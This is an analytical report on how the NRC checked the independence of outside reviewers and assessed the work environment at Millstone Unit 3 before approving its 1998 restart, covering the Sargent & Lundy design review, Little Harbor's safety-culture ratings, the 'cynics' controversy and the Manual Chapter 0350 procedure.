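The August 1996 order required the licensee to propose a firm and let the NRC reject it. The licensee proposed Sargent & Lundy on 18 December 1996 and added to or corrected its proposal three times by late March. The staff then examined whether the firm was competent, whether it had helped design or build Unit 3, and whether it had a financial interest in the unit. Callan reports that neither the firm nor its subsidiaries, retirement plan or savings plan directly owned stocks or bonds in Northeast Utilities or the other companies on the unit's licence.

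NRC staff also interviewed each of the firm's specialists, who had to complete a written conflict-of-interest statement. Specialists could not have a financial interest in the licence holders, the reactor's manufacturer or the company that designed the plant, or any earlier technical involvement with Unit 3. The staff repeated these checks for everyone who joined later. In all, about 100 people worked as technical reviewers.

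During the contract, Sargent & Lundy could not take or seek other work at any Northeast Utilities plant, and it would not seek any for 12 months afterwards. This reduced the temptation to please the client, but a year was a short wait for the chance to work for a client with several reactors. The licensee had also proposed Sargent & Lundy for the outside check at Unit 1, so the firm could hope for a second large contract until the licensee put that unit on hold.

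The firm had one earlier connection with Unit 3, having worked on how ordinary equipment might affect safety systems that have to withstand an earthquake. The NRC excluded it from that part of the review. Gene Imbro, who ran the NRC's oversight of the outside check, told the advisory council in June 1997 that Parsons, the firm checking Unit 2, would review that part instead.

The work began before the NRC had finished all these checks. The NRC approved Sargent & Lundy conditionally on 7 April 1997, while it waited for sworn statements about financial independence. It reviewed the statements and gave final approval on 1 August, two months after the firm had started work. Callan reports no problem with the statements. But if the staff had found a conflict in July, they would have had to either discard the firm's work or accept it from a firm that had broken the rules.

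### Rules for talking to the company

Engineers who check a plant have to ask its owner for documents and explanations, and the owner can use those conversations to talk them out of a finding. To prevent this, the NRC approved a communication protocol. NRC staff monitored all but administrative exchanges between the firm and the licensee, and most exchanges had to be in writing. The firm's technical reviewers had little direct contact with the licensee's staff and did most of their work away from Millstone.

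Because discrepancy reports went to the NRC and the licensee at the same time, the licensee could not negotiate over a finding before the regulator saw it. Both also received invalid reports, so a manager could not quietly drop one that a reviewer had opened. The website let residents follow the exchange, although in August 1997 the council's co-chair was still planning to ask the firm for more timely information on the reports' status.

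These rules slowed the work. Callan called the exchange of technical information "time consuming and inefficient". The licensee often did not understand how much information Sargent & Lundy wanted, or gave an unclear answer, and the firm had to write again. Two engineers talking over a drawing might have settled the same question quickly. In June 1997 the firm was scheduled to report in about November, although its executive vice president expected that date to slip. The final report was not due until about 30 May 1998. The protocol was not the only cause of the delay, because the NRC had also drawn wider boundaries around the chosen systems than the licensee had, and the licensee was still making repairs.

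### Naming the systems last

A sample can mislead if the company knows in advance which systems are in it. Suppose a licensee finds 95 of every 100 faults in the systems it expects outsiders to examine, but only 70 of every 100 elsewhere. If the outside engineers found all 5 that remained in their sample and assumed a similar number elsewhere, they would underestimate the true number, 30, by a factor of six. The simplest remedy is to name the systems only after the company has finished its search.

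The NRC did this for only part of the sample. It gave Sargent & Lundy the first four systems on 3 June 1997, six weeks before the licensee declared its search complete. Residents had already worried that the licensee would learn the list early. Taylor had responded by inviting the advisory council to recommend one or two systems, chosen by any method it liked, but had promised only that the NRC would consider its recommendations. The NRC later accepted the council's whole selection.

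Only the public draw on 17 July came after the search. Three members of the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council had reviewed the candidates for risk and safety significance and put the nine groups in a sealed envelope. The NRC described the people who drew as members of the public, but the minutes printed by the council show that they were state legislators. Senator Melodie Peters drew the ventilation group from a hat, and Representative Andrea Stillman drew the diesel generators. Council member Frank Rothen, a vice president at Northeast Utilities, left the meeting before the draw.

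The licensee could not have known the result of the draw, but it may have known the candidates. The three council members used data from both the NRC and the licensee, and consulted both about how to group the systems. Before the NRC chose its own four, one of its risk analysts had spent a week with the licensee's risk specialists, so the licensee, if alert, could have guessed reasonably well which systems interested the staff. Guessing would have helped it less with the draw, because to be safe it would have had to search all 24 candidates with special care, more than a quarter of the 88 systems in its review. The NRC also did not send the council its list until early July.

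### Who checked the checkers?

The NRC's site coordinator was there mainly to protect Sargent & Lundy's independence, by monitoring the firm's contacts with the licensee during plant visits, meetings and telephone calls. The NRC described this as a full-time presence on site, though the coordinator's 1,545 recorded hours average about 29 a week. The NRC spent 12,253 hours in total on its inspections and the coordinator, about one hour for every 13 that Sargent & Lundy worked.

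Inspectors spent much of their time checking the licensee. For example, they spent 1,776 hours on the charging system, which Sargent & Lundy had not reviewed. Only one inspection, which took 1,568 hours, was entirely about how the firm was doing its job. Seven inspectors examined its work in several visits between July and October 1997. They found that reviewers did not hesitate to open discrepancy reports, and saw no evidence that managers had tried to prevent or minimize them. But they criticized the firm's operations group for departing from its instructions and failing to anticipate which documents it would need. Callan reports that the firm corrected these weaknesses.

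The NRC made Sargent & Lundy reissue editorial errors as valid reports. These errors mattered little for safety, but if the firm had been free to decide what was too small to report, the NRC would have had a weaker basis for looking for patterns.

Connecticut's advisory council provided a second set of observers. Two of its 14 members, with two alternates, acted as its official observers. A written agreement gave them access to confidential material and set out what they should do if they disagreed with the NRC's team. Council members, who were volunteers, took part in two or three conference calls a week and travelled to both firms' offices. In May 1997 the council expected a budget of only $15,000 a year. Several members had worked in the nuclear field, including a co-chair who was a former vice president of Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer. The council needed nuclear expertise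 as much as the NRC did, and had to look for it among much the same people.

The council did not believe the safeguards made the contractors independent. In March 1997 its members agreed to drop the word "Independent" from the program's name. They told the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, that because of the nature of the industry and the need for expertise, no contractor could be seen as "literally or really independent". They continued to take part because they thought close monitoring could bring the contractors nearer to that standard.

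The council had some influence. It had pressed for a way to judge how serious each finding was, and it counted the four significance levels as a major accomplishment. At its July 1997 meeting, Imbro presented the levels and the NRC's likely response to each. The staff put them in a letter to the licensee six months later, after months of findings had come in, and relaxed part of the test. In the July version, multiple Level 4 errors could have been enough to widen the outside check. In the January 1998 letter, such errors also had to cast doubt on the design basis, and the licensee had to have failed to deal with them. Also in January, the council said that the number of discrepancy reports made it question the licensee's work on systems outside the sample. But it had no power to widen the check, and the NRC decided not to.

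The council also wanted a state inspector at the plants. A bill to create the post had failed in the Connecticut legislature during a difficult budget year, so in May 1997 the council asked whether the NRC's fines against Northeast Utilities could pay for it. Jackson replied in July that a fine already paid had to go to the federal treasury, and that the NRC had little freedom to accept such projects in place of future fines. She suggested that the council might discuss the funding with Northeast Utilities, which would then have been paying for another of its own overseers.

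### Does it matter who pays?

The best test of the residents' objection comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants.

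The researchers left about half of the plants under the existing system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff revisited a random selection of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate emissions, but when the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives were at fault, not just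 a few dishonest auditors.

The NRC adopted some of the same remedies at Millstone, but not those that dealt with payment:

| Remedy in Gujarat | Position at Millstone |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned the auditor at random | Absent: the licensee proposed the firm, and the NRC could only accept or reject it |
| A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee | Absent: the licensee paid the firm |
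| Technical staff repeated a random sample of measurements | Partly present: NRC inspectors rechecked some work, but chose what to recheck |
| Auditors earned more for accurate reports | Absent from the safeguards that the NRC described |

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The study was also a single experiment, on routine measurements by auditors who depended on repeat business from the plants. Sargent & Lundy had a one-off contract, a temporary ban on other work for the client, and a regulator monitoring its technical exchanges with the licensee. The Gujarat result is a good reason to distrust an auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays, but it is not evidence that Sargent & Lundy slanted its findings.

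In Gujarat, auditors gave false readings that put plants just within the legal limit, which suggests where to look for signs of bias. The closest equivalent at Millstone was the line between Level 3 and Level 4, because only Level 4 findings could wait until after restart. A firm that wanted to please its client could have reported hundreds of small errors and still wrongly graded the inconvenient ones as Level 4.

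The NRC checked about 70 Level 4 reports and upheld the firm's grading, which makes widespread undergrading improbable but can't exclude a few cases. If the inspectors had picked those 70 at random, finding no errors would still have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 22 wrongly graded reports among the 580 at that level, more than the 18 the firm had placed at Level 3. The check was stronger than a random sample because the inspectors concentrated on reports where a grading error was most likely.

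The licensee could also influence the result after the firm issued a report. In about a quarter of the reports closed by May 1998, Sargent & Lundy accepted the licensee's argument that there was no discrepancy. Many of these reversals were probably justified, since reviewers working from incomplete documents will raise false alarms. But the pattern would look the same if the firm had given in too easily. The NRC recognized this risk and had its inspectors check a sample of these reports too.

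The NRC could have chosen the firm itself and still made the licensee pay, for example through a fixed fee into an account the licensee did not control. Jackson's reply about the fines suggests that federal rules on money might have made this difficult. It would also have answered only half of the residents' objection, because Sargent & Lundy would still have needed other utilities as customers, however it was paid at Millstone. The best protection against that pressure was for the NRC to repeat enough of the firm's work that it would probably catch a lenient finding.

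## How did outsiders judge whether Millstone's workers could speak up?

Sargent & Lundy's reviewers could check a valve against a drawing, but that check couldn't show whether a mechanic was afraid to report a mismatch. The NRC's Millstone Independent Review Group had found that the agency had little expertise in this area. It also reported that NRC staff had underestimated the risk of a chilling effect, in which workers keep quiet after seeing a colleague suffer for speaking up. On 24 October 1996 the NRC (1996) released those findings and ordered the licensee to bring in outsiders to oversee how it treated people who raised concerns.

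### What the order required

The licensee had 60 days to write a comprehensive plan for resolving workers' safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them, and to start carrying it out. The plan had to address the causes that the NRC's review group and the licensee's investigators had identified. The licensee also had 30 days to propose an outside body to oversee the plan. The NRC had to approve both the overseers and their method, and nobody who had worked directly on the activities under review could be an overseer.

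The overseers had a broader job than the engineers. They had to watch how managers handled concerns, survey employees, audit the company's technical answers and, where necessary, investigate alleged harassment. The order gave them unrestricted access to the site once they had met the NRC's entry requirements. They had to report their findings and recommendations to the NRC and the licensee at the same time, at least every quarter, and the licensee had to answer each recommendation.

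If a worker told the overseers about a safety problem he had reported to nobody else, they first had to encourage him to take it to the licensee or, if he would not, to the NRC. If he refused both, they had to accept the allegation and forward it to the NRC themselves. They could reveal his name only to people who needed to know it, but they could not withhold it from the NRC. These rules protected a worker who feared his managers but offered less to one who also distrusted the NRC.

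The order had no end date. The NRC planned to review the need for the overseers 12 to 24 months after the plan took effect, and the overseers would stay until the licensee showed through its performance that it had corrected the original problems.

### What the licensee built

The licensee let employees design much of the plan. A task force of volunteers from staff, contractors and the union issued a report in January 1997 that listed more than 130 actions. The plan included many activities but few ways to tell whether it had worked. Mike Morris, the chairman of Northeast Utilities, later told the Commission that the company had started "without a clear definition in our own minds" of what it hoped to accomplish, according to the transcript of NRC's *Briefing on Selected Issues Related to Proposed Restart of Millstone Unit 3* (1998).

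The employee concerns program grew from three or four full-time staff to about 25 by April 1998, about 15 of them contractors. Callan describes how it handled a case. An interviewer wrote down the concern, checked the wording with the worker and tried to settle the matter informally. The interviewer kept the worker's identity confidential even if the worker had not asked. If the informal attempt failed, the staff classified the concern and recommended a way to resolve it. An investigator then decided whether the facts supported the concern, and the program kept the worker informed.

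About 16 employee volunteers joined a separate body, the Employee Concerns Oversight Panel. They monitored the concerns program and the general atmosphere at the plant, and reported to Bruce Kenyon, the licensee's president. Every quarter the panel surveyed about 300 people, using a core group of 40 to 50 as a benchmark. It also ran quick surveys after incidents that might frighten people. The panel had to approve the restart, but it had too few full-time members to function properly until October 1997.

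The licensee added an Executive Review Board later that year, after managers had mishandled several disciplinary cases. The board reviewed written reprimands, suspensions, demotions, removals and dismissals of employees and contractors before managers imposed them. Its main task was to consider whether the action might punish someone for raising a safety concern, or look that way. Its four members were the managers responsible for operations, human resources, contracts and the safety-conscious work environment. The chair of the employee panel also attended.

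The board made it harder for a manager to dismiss a critic on his own authority. It had less control over informal punishment, because a manager could stop inviting someone to meetings or give him dull assignments without submitting a proposal to the board.

Kenyon told the Commission in May 1998 that all but one of the licensee's officers and about 85% of its directors were new to their positions since his arrival in September 1996. Staff also rated their managers in periodic surveys on a scale from 1 to 8. The average rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997, then only to 5.80 by November 1997. The licensee gave the lowest-rated managers individual improvement plans and removed many of them from their posts.

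### How Little Harbor Consultants measured change

In December 1996, the licensee proposed Little Harbor Consultants as the overseer. The firm's team leader had chaired a review team at Comanche Peak, a Texas nuclear plant that had also needed outside verification. Another member had coordinated an employee concerns program, and a third was a lawyer who specialized in wrongful dismissal and discrimination. NRC staff interviewed each member by telephone, and the firm certified under oath that it was financially independent of the licensee.

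Like Sargent & Lundy, Little Harbor began work before the paperwork was complete. It started its first interviews in June 1997. The order required approval of the firm's oversight plan before the firm put it into effect, but the NRC did not approve the plan until 14 July. The NRC gave the firm itself final approval on 19 August.

Little Harbor drew up 12 attributes of an ideal safety culture and compared Millstone with them. It used interviews, observation of daily work, investigations of incidents, and reviews of the licensee's programs. From late 1997 it rated each attribute on a colour scale that ran from red (a significant weakness) through yellow minus, yellow and yellow plus to green (world class). An attribute rated red or yellow minus was not good enough for restart.

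The firm then grouped the 12 attributes under four criteria that the licensee had written for itself, and rated each criterion too. Callan gives the four criteria in full but does not list the attributes. The table shows each criterion with some of the evidence available by spring 1998.

| What the licensee had to demonstrate | Evidence by spring 1998 |
|---|---|
| Employees are willing to raise concerns | Little Harbor's second round of interviews was more positive than its first |
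| Management is effective in evaluating, prioritizing and resolving employees' issues | Little Harbor questioned the classification of only 3 of 100 condition reports |
| The concerns program is effective in addressing issues that other channels have not resolved | 88% of the people contacted said they would use the program again |
| Line managers are effective in finding and resolving weaknesses in the safety-conscious work environment | The number of known trouble spots fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine in March 1998 |

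For the first criterion, Little Harbor interviewed 239 people in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, from every work group and department. It asked about workers' willingness to raise concerns, their confidence that the company would handle safety concerns properly, whether people at the site had a questioning attitude, and the general work environment. According to NRC's *Director's Decision Pursuant to 10 CFR 2.206* (1998), Little Harbor found improvements on the first three subjects and in the absence of a chilling effect. Neither the decision nor Callan's paper gives the share of people who answered each way, so readers can't tell whether the share willing to raise concerns rose from, say, 60% to 75% or from 95% to 98%.

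Little Harbor's reviews of the licensee's programs contain more detail, and they were often critical. In May 1997 the firm reported that the comprehensive plan lacked clear criteria for success and methods of measurement. In July it found that the concerns staff did not always follow their own manual or resolve cases properly, and that some employees had lost confidence in them. The firm kept reading case files, interviewing people who had raised concerns and watching staff take new cases. By December it was satisfied that the program was effective. The July findings make this later approval more believable, because a firm that wanted only to please its client would probably not have published them at a meeting with the regulator.

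However, Little Harbor's last ratings before restart came early, given how much it still had to check. By the end of March 1998, it had made about 111 recommendations. It had fully accepted the licensee's response to 43 and accepted another 24 responses subject to monitoring the results. It still had to evaluate 40 responses, and the licensee had not answered the other four recommendations. On 7 April, Little Harbor rated the licensee acceptable on all four criteria with more than a third of its recommendations unsettled, though many of these may have been minor.

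Little Harbor was also judging improvements that it had helped to design. Sargent & Lundy's reviewers could do most of their work away from Millstone, but Little Harbor had to spend time there to study the workplace. Its advice presumably made the programs better, but also gave the firm an interest in seeing them succeed.

NRC staff relied heavily on Little Harbor, so they checked its work as well as the licensee's. In December 1997 and January 1998 an NRC team found that the firm had not been formally tracking the licensee's answers to its recommendations and had not yet evaluated the employee panel. Little Harbor's first quarterly report mostly referred readers to presentation slides. The firm corrected these faults. The team also read 18 of the concerns program's case files and found the investigations unbiased and their conclusions properly supported, though program staff had closed one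 case too soon. Callan concluded that the NRC could have high confidence in the firm's assessment.

### When a falling number is not good news

Some of the licensee's figures were hard to interpret. The trouble spots in the table, which the licensee called focus areas, were parts of the organization where something threatened the safety-conscious work environment. The NRC noticed that the list had stopped growing even though staff were still intervening in new disputes. The licensee explained that it no longer listed problems it had caught early and begun to deal with. The NRC accepted this policy but warned that the count might no longer be a useful indicator. The fall from 33 focus areas to nine is therefore weak evidence for the fourth criterion.

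The number of complaints to the NRC was ambiguous for a different reason. The NRC received 71 allegations about Millstone in 1996 and 74 in 1997, the most for any nuclear site that year. The review group had treated a lower average, 42 a year, as a sign that the licensee's own channels were failing. Callan now argued that a high number did not by itself show a poor environment, because managers were urging people to speak and other recovering plants had also seen high numbers. Either explanation may be right for its period, but if a high count can accompany both failure and recovery, it cannot be used to tell them apart.

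It is more informative to compare where workers took their concerns:

| | Concerns to the licensee | Allegations to the NRC | Licensee's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 71 | 57% |
| 1997 | 199 | 74 | 73% |
| January–February 1998 | 47 | 10 | 82% |

The totals may count some problems twice, because a worker can report to both the licensee and the NRC, and the NRC refers some allegations back to the licensee. But the number of concerns that reached the licensee doubled in a year, while the number that reached the NRC hardly changed. The licensee upheld about 55% of the concerns in both years, so the increase was not mainly unfounded complaints. The increase is better evidence of willingness to speak up than favorable interview answers, because each of these people took a risk by coming forward.

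### Retaliation while the outsiders were watching

In July 1997 the licensee disciplined current and former members of its training department, which led to allegations of discrimination and of a chilling effect on their colleagues. In July and August managers acted against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. Kenyon later told the Commission that the company had concluded their discharge was retaliatory and had reinstated them. On 7 August, amid these events, the licensee issued a formal policy that all employees and contractors could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

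A third incident occurred while the NRC's evaluation team was at the plant that winter. The licensee removed a maintenance manager and transferred him elsewhere, and people who worked for him questioned the decision.

The NRC read these episodes partly as signs of recovery, because it thought the licensee had shown that it could admit mistakes and act promptly to correct them. The licensee had also set up the review board in response to the first two incidents. The NRC's reading is somewhat persuasive, because the company's own investigators had found in January 1996 that managers were generally unable to admit they were wrong. A large workforce will always have some disputes of this kind, so it would be unreasonable to require a year without any.

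But Little Harbor had investigated both of the summer cases and reported on them at meetings with the NRC. Managers who know that a regulator is following a case have strong reasons to reverse a bad decision. Their response shows that the company and its overseers together could correct retaliation, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would have done alone. It would also have helped if the NRC had decided beforehand what counted as a good response. Without such a standard, both the absence of retaliation and a case of retaliation that the company later corrected counted as progress.

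### The dispute over "cynics"

The next controversy began in the Nuclear Oversight department, the licensee's internal quality watchdog, which had also housed the employee concerns program until early December 1997. On 11 January 1998 the department's vice president met his three directors, an assistant and a consultant to prepare for a team-building session. Each of the six contributed about three strengths and three weaknesses of the department, which the consultant turned into a one-page list called Focus 98. The list included an "inability to 'isolate' cynics from group culture" among the areas needing improvement, and also mentioned "pockets of negativism".

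The consultant's draft went back to the participants for review, and none commented. But when the department's managers and first-line supervisors received it on 21 January, several objected to the wording about cynics. The vice president and directors were surprised but eventually agreed that the phrase was badly chosen. Another consultant, who was running the session, suggested that the list not be distributed further. The participants agreed, and most handed in their copies.

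The NRC still learned of the document on 29 January, and the vice president apologized to his whole department the same day.

On 2 February two campaign groups, the Citizens Awareness Network and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, petitioned the NRC to revoke the licences of all three Millstone units. They argued that the list showed senior management still had a policy of undermining a safety-conscious workplace, and that the chilled atmosphere had persisted through two years of close scrutiny. They also wanted the NRC to refer the alleged attempt to destroy the list to the Department of Justice as a possible obstruction of justice.

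The NRC made the licensee explain itself under oath, and its staff separately interviewed eight people involved. On 1 June Samuel Collins, the director of its reactor office, denied both requests. He found that the list was an informal set of discussion points, not policy, and that the disputed phrase was "no more than poorly selected terminology". The participants had generally agreed to leave their copies behind, and the company had no duty to give the list to the NRC. Collins also relied on Little Harbor's findings and the NRC's own evaluation as evidence that the environment had improved.

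The petitioners claimed too much, because a page of notes from a planning meeting does not prove a policy, and the licensee reported that no one who had raised concerns had faced any action for doing so. But Collins's reasoning addresses policy better than attitude. Six people at or near the top of the department responsible for finding faults had seen nothing wrong with listing their failure to isolate certain colleagues as a weakness. The licensee said these were people who had ill feelings toward the company and were trying to impose their views on others, but that description would also fit many of the people who had been right about Millstone before 1996.

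The supervisors' reaction, however, is evidence that they, at least, were prepared to object in this department. They criticized their vice president's document to his face, and he gave way.

The licensee hired another consulting firm, Nilsson and Associates, to find out whether the affair had frightened anyone. The firm interviewed 56 people who worked in the department or dealt with it, and none indicated that the list had made them reluctant to raise concerns.

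### What workers might not tell an interviewer

Employees who are reluctant to raise concerns have an obvious reason to hide it from a consultant hired by their employer. If Nilsson and Associates had picked its 56 people at random and all of them had answered honestly, a result of zero would give 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the group they came from were reluctant. If only one reluctant person in four would admit it, the same result would be compatible with a true figure of about 21%. The interviews cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth. Interviewing more people would reduce the effect of chance but not the concealment.

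Research on other workplaces suggests that employees often conceal concerns. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* found that most of the 40 employees interviewed had at some point kept a concern from a supervisor. The most common reason they gave was fear that others would see or label them negatively, which would damage relationships they valued. The employees did tell the researchers about their silence, so interviews can uncover it when the interviewer has no role in the employee's future. At Millstone, however, anyone who followed the public meetings knew that Little Harbor's ratings would affect the restart, so workers who wanted their plant to reopen had a reason to give encouraging answers even if they trusted Little Harbor completely.

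The study also suggests that the word "cynics" was more serious than the NRC's decision implies. If people keep quiet mainly because they fear a label, a manager can silence them without any reprimand or dismissal for the Executive Review Board to review.

Plant-wide interviews can also miss fear that is concentrated in a few work groups. The 1997 cases arose in particular groups, such as the training department and the contractors on motor-operated valves. About 2,600 people answered the licensee's leadership survey in November 1997. If that was roughly the size of the workforce, Little Harbor's 298 interviews reached about one person in nine, or about one member of a ten-person crew. That person's fear would hardly change the site-wide result, and if Little Harbor reported results by crew, the manager could easily guess who had complained. The employee panel was better suited to finding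 such groups because it surveyed individual work groups and met with those in difficulty.

The NRC's current inspection guidance calls for focus groups, individual interviews, structured observation of selected work activities by two different assessors, and a review of documents such as earlier investigations into the causes of failures. Little Harbor used much the same methods, except for the paired observers. Its conclusion is most credible where independent kinds of evidence agree. Interview results improved, workers took many more concerns to the licensee, and case files showed that investigators handled those concerns properly. Fear alone would be unlikely to produce that combination, though it could still have persisted in parts of the plant.

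Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council was less confident in January 1998. Its members had attended the public meetings but not Little Harbor's private working sessions. The council said that whether the culture had changed enough was "still a subjective judgement" and reported that some employees were still not comfortable raising safety concerns with management. The first interviews had taken place six months earlier, and the second round had not begun.

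Little Harbor qualified its approval in April, noting that an extraordinary level of resources was going into supporting and overseeing the work environment. The concerns program had 25 staff, new managers were being closely observed, and the regulator was holding regular public meetings about the managers' behavior. The firm could measure how willing workers were to speak up under those conditions, but not how willing they would be once the attention and money were gone. In May 1998 the Commission accepted that the improvements supported restarting Unit 3, on condition that Little Harbor continued its oversight (NRC, 1999).

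## How did the NRC decide that the plants could restart?

Sargent & Lundy and Little Harbor reported on Millstone Unit 3, but neither firm could decide whether it was ready to run. NRC staff had to combine the firms' reports with their own inspections, judge which remaining defects mattered, and recommend for or against restart. They followed Manual Chapter 0350, the procedure for extended shutdowns, and used a later edition at Davis-Besse. The procedure produced a written list of conditions in both cases, but the people who checked the conditions and made the final decision were different at each plant.

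### Manual Chapter 0350 step by step

The administrator of one of the NRC's four regional offices decides whether a plant belongs under the chapter, and the director of the reactor office must agree. The current edition, NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), links this decision to the agency's routine oversight, in which the NRC uses inspection findings and performance indicators to place each plant in one of five columns. A plant in the fifth column, for unacceptable performance, goes under the chapter. Every quarter, the administrator must consider whether a plant in the fourth column should too. A plant can also be placed under the chapter after a significant safety event or a shutdown to deal with poor performance.

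The administrator also considers how well the licensee understands its own problems. If the licensee is still discovering them, that is a reason to use the chapter, but routine oversight may be enough if it knows what went wrong and has a suitable plan. This factor would clearly have supported using the chapter for Millstone Unit 3 in the summer of 1996, when the licensee added 306 deficiencies to its list in 12 days.

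The administrator then appoints a panel of about nine NRC employees. They normally include regional and headquarters managers, the senior inspector stationed at the plant and, if needed, a risk analyst. To make a decision, the panel needs its chair or vice chair and at least three other members, including one from headquarters. A charter sets out the panel's duties, and a process plan assigns the inspections.

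The panel's main tool is the restart checklist. The panel adds any issue with more than very low risk significance, even if it had nothing to do with the shutdown. It also adds violations that the NRC has formally cited, breakdowns in control of the plant's design, and repeated failures by managers to stop old problems from coming back. A final, broader criterion covers any condition that leaves the NRC without assurance that the licensee will operate safely, such as a widespread breakdown in the safety-conscious work environment.

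The NRC and the licensee are supposed to agree on the checklist. This makes it harder for the licensee to claim later that it misunderstood what the NRC wanted, but it also gives the licensee a chance to argue for removing items. The regional administrator has to approve the checklist, which gives some protection against this.

The panel closes an item after the licensee corrects the problem and inspectors check the correction, and it records which inspection report supports its decision. It can defer an issue until after restart if it documents why. Once the items are closed, the panel holds a public meeting near the plant and sends a written recommendation to the regional administrator and the director of the reactor office. It should also have asked NRC staff whether they have concerns about the restart. The regional administrator makes the decision, and the director and a deputy executive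 director must concur. If the Commission ordered the shutdown, it may also have to approve the restart.

The panel usually stays in place for three to six months after restart. Before it disbands, the licensee should have an effective long-term improvement program, a working corrective action program, a record of safe and improving operation, and adequate controls on whatever caused the shutdown.

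### From restart guidelines to continuing oversight

The NRC developed this procedure over many years. *Staff Guidelines Concerning Plant Restart Approval* (Stello, 1988) added general criteria to guidelines the agency had issued that July. By the time of the Millstone shutdown, the NRC had a chapter called "Staff Guidelines for Restart Approval", with an appendix of generic examples that staff used to write a checklist for each plant. The instructions for combining this checklist with the wider restart plan were evidently unclear, because *Change Notice 98-020* (NRC, 1998) announced a revision to clarify how the two were related. The revision came out on December 31, 1998, too late to apply to Unit 3.

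The March 2001 edition, which was in force when Davis-Besse shut down, also covered returning a plant to routine oversight. But the NRC still described the chapter's first aim as providing guidelines for "entering and exiting the restart approval process". The current edition has broader aims, including assurance that the licensee will operate the plant safely after restart.

Several of the changes to the chapter came from the Davis-Besse case. In June 2005 the NRC revised its title and the entry condition for significant operational events, as the task force on the lessons of Davis-Besse had recommended. That December the NRC added a section on communication and made changes that the Davis-Besse panel had suggested. A year later it revised the chapter to cover safety culture more fully. The 2018 edition drew on another long shutdown, at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, and the 2023 edition only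 reflected a reorganization of the NRC.

The NRC's oversight reforms of 2025 and 2026 have not changed Chapter 0350. The manual's table of contents for 28 August 2026 still lists the October 2023 edition (NRC, 2026). But the NRC has reissued two documents that the chapter relies on, one for rating the significance of inspection findings (30 April 2026) and one for assigning plants to columns (14 May 2026). A stricter or more lenient rule in either could change which plants come under the chapter and which findings go on the checklist, even if the chapter stays the same.

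The NRC handles some other long shutdowns separately. The NRC's *Implementation of the Reactor Oversight Process at Reactor Facilities* (2025) covers shutdowns unrelated to performance, and its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program for Restart of Reactor Facilities* (2025) covers reactors that their owners closed permanently and now want to reopen. Chapter 0350 remains the procedure for plants whose licensees the NRC has reason to doubt.

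### Millstone: 83 items and a team of 14

For each Millstone unit, the staff wrote a Restart Assessment Plan that combined the relevant parts of Chapter 0350 with the two orders of 1996 and the unit's own history. Unit 3's plan listed 83 significant items. The licensee documented its work on them in 216 packages, and the staff reviewed each package and did any inspection they thought necessary before closing it. Callan reported that some early packages had been too poor to review, but said their quality had improved substantially over the past year. The staff had closed 210 of the packages by 18 May 1998.

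Closed packages are evidence that a company has finished a set of tasks, but they don't show whether its people can run a reactor. To find out, the NRC sent 14 inspectors to Unit 3 from 13 to 24 April 1998. They came from all four regions and from headquarters, and spent more than 2,000 hours on the inspection. The licensee was heating the plant without starting the chain reaction, and the inspectors watched operators take it from one operating mode to the next. (The modes are numbered states, which run from cold shutdown, Mode 5, to startup, Mode 2, and then full operation.)

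The team concluded that Unit 3's staff, management and equipment could support a restart, but that the licensee had to correct two problems first. Operators had performed poorly when they first heated the plant, although the team saw no similar weakness in later operations. Workers had also left two valves in the wrong position and made mistakes in the records of valve and breaker positions. The licensee still had about 75 items of its own to finish before startup.

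Other evidence was less encouraging. Workers started only 60% of the jobs on the three-day schedule and finished 54% on time. The licensee missed the real cause of air binding in the boric acid transfer pumps, so its repair failed. NRC inspectors had warned about air binding in another system the year before. During a recent repair to a leaking valve, workers overlooked several signs that the valve's stem had separated from its disc, and they did not fully plan for what might go wrong. Senior managers responded by halting work across the site.

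Callan judged that these lapses did not affect the condition of the safety systems. He found the corrective action program adequate for restart but still maturing, and said that only long-term performance would show how effective it was. The staff therefore planned another team inspection in about a year.

### The Commission's vote

Unit 3 needed the Commission's authorization to restart because it was in Category 3 of the watch list. The commissioners had held briefings about once a quarter since January 1997. At the meeting on 1 May 1998, they heard from the licensee, its outside overseers, the NRC staff, state and local officials, and members of the public.

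The Commission dealt with the hardest organizational issues first. On 19 May it accepted that three areas were good enough for restart: the handling of workers' concerns, the licensee's internal oversight and quality assurance, and the NRC's plans for monitoring deferred work. It attached three conditions on continued oversight and inspection, including keeping Little Harbor in place. Callan recommended restart nine days later.

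The Commission authorized Unit 3's restart in June. Under the arrangement it had set out in May, this moved the unit back to Category 2. Callan, the NRC's executive director for operations, then had to confirm that the staff had completed the relevant parts of Chapter 0350 before approving the startup. This meant the commissioners did not have to judge details such as valve positions, which they were poorly placed to do, but the official who had recommended the restart also confirmed that the last conditions had been met.

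### Which defects could wait?

Some defects more serious than Sargent & Lundy's Level 4 findings could also wait until after restart, as long as the affected equipment was operable. Equipment is operable if it can still perform its safety function, even if it is degraded or does not fully meet its documented requirements. NRC guidance known as Generic Letter 91-18 allowed a licensee to run a reactor with a known defect of this kind while it arranged a correction.

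At Unit 3 the rule affected four requests to change the licence, and two more that the licensee thought it might have to make. All six involved "unreviewed safety questions", the NRC's term for changes that went beyond the safety analysis it had already accepted. The licensee told the staff that the systems concerned were operable or would be by restart, so the NRC did not have to rule on the requests before then. The staff intended to review the licensee's reasoning before the reactor started.

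A local group, the Citizens Regulatory Commission, had asked to intervene in two of these cases. One concerned the recirculation spray system, where an earlier repair had damaged the piping. Because the licensee had declared the system operable, the restart did not have to wait for the outcome of the group's challenge.

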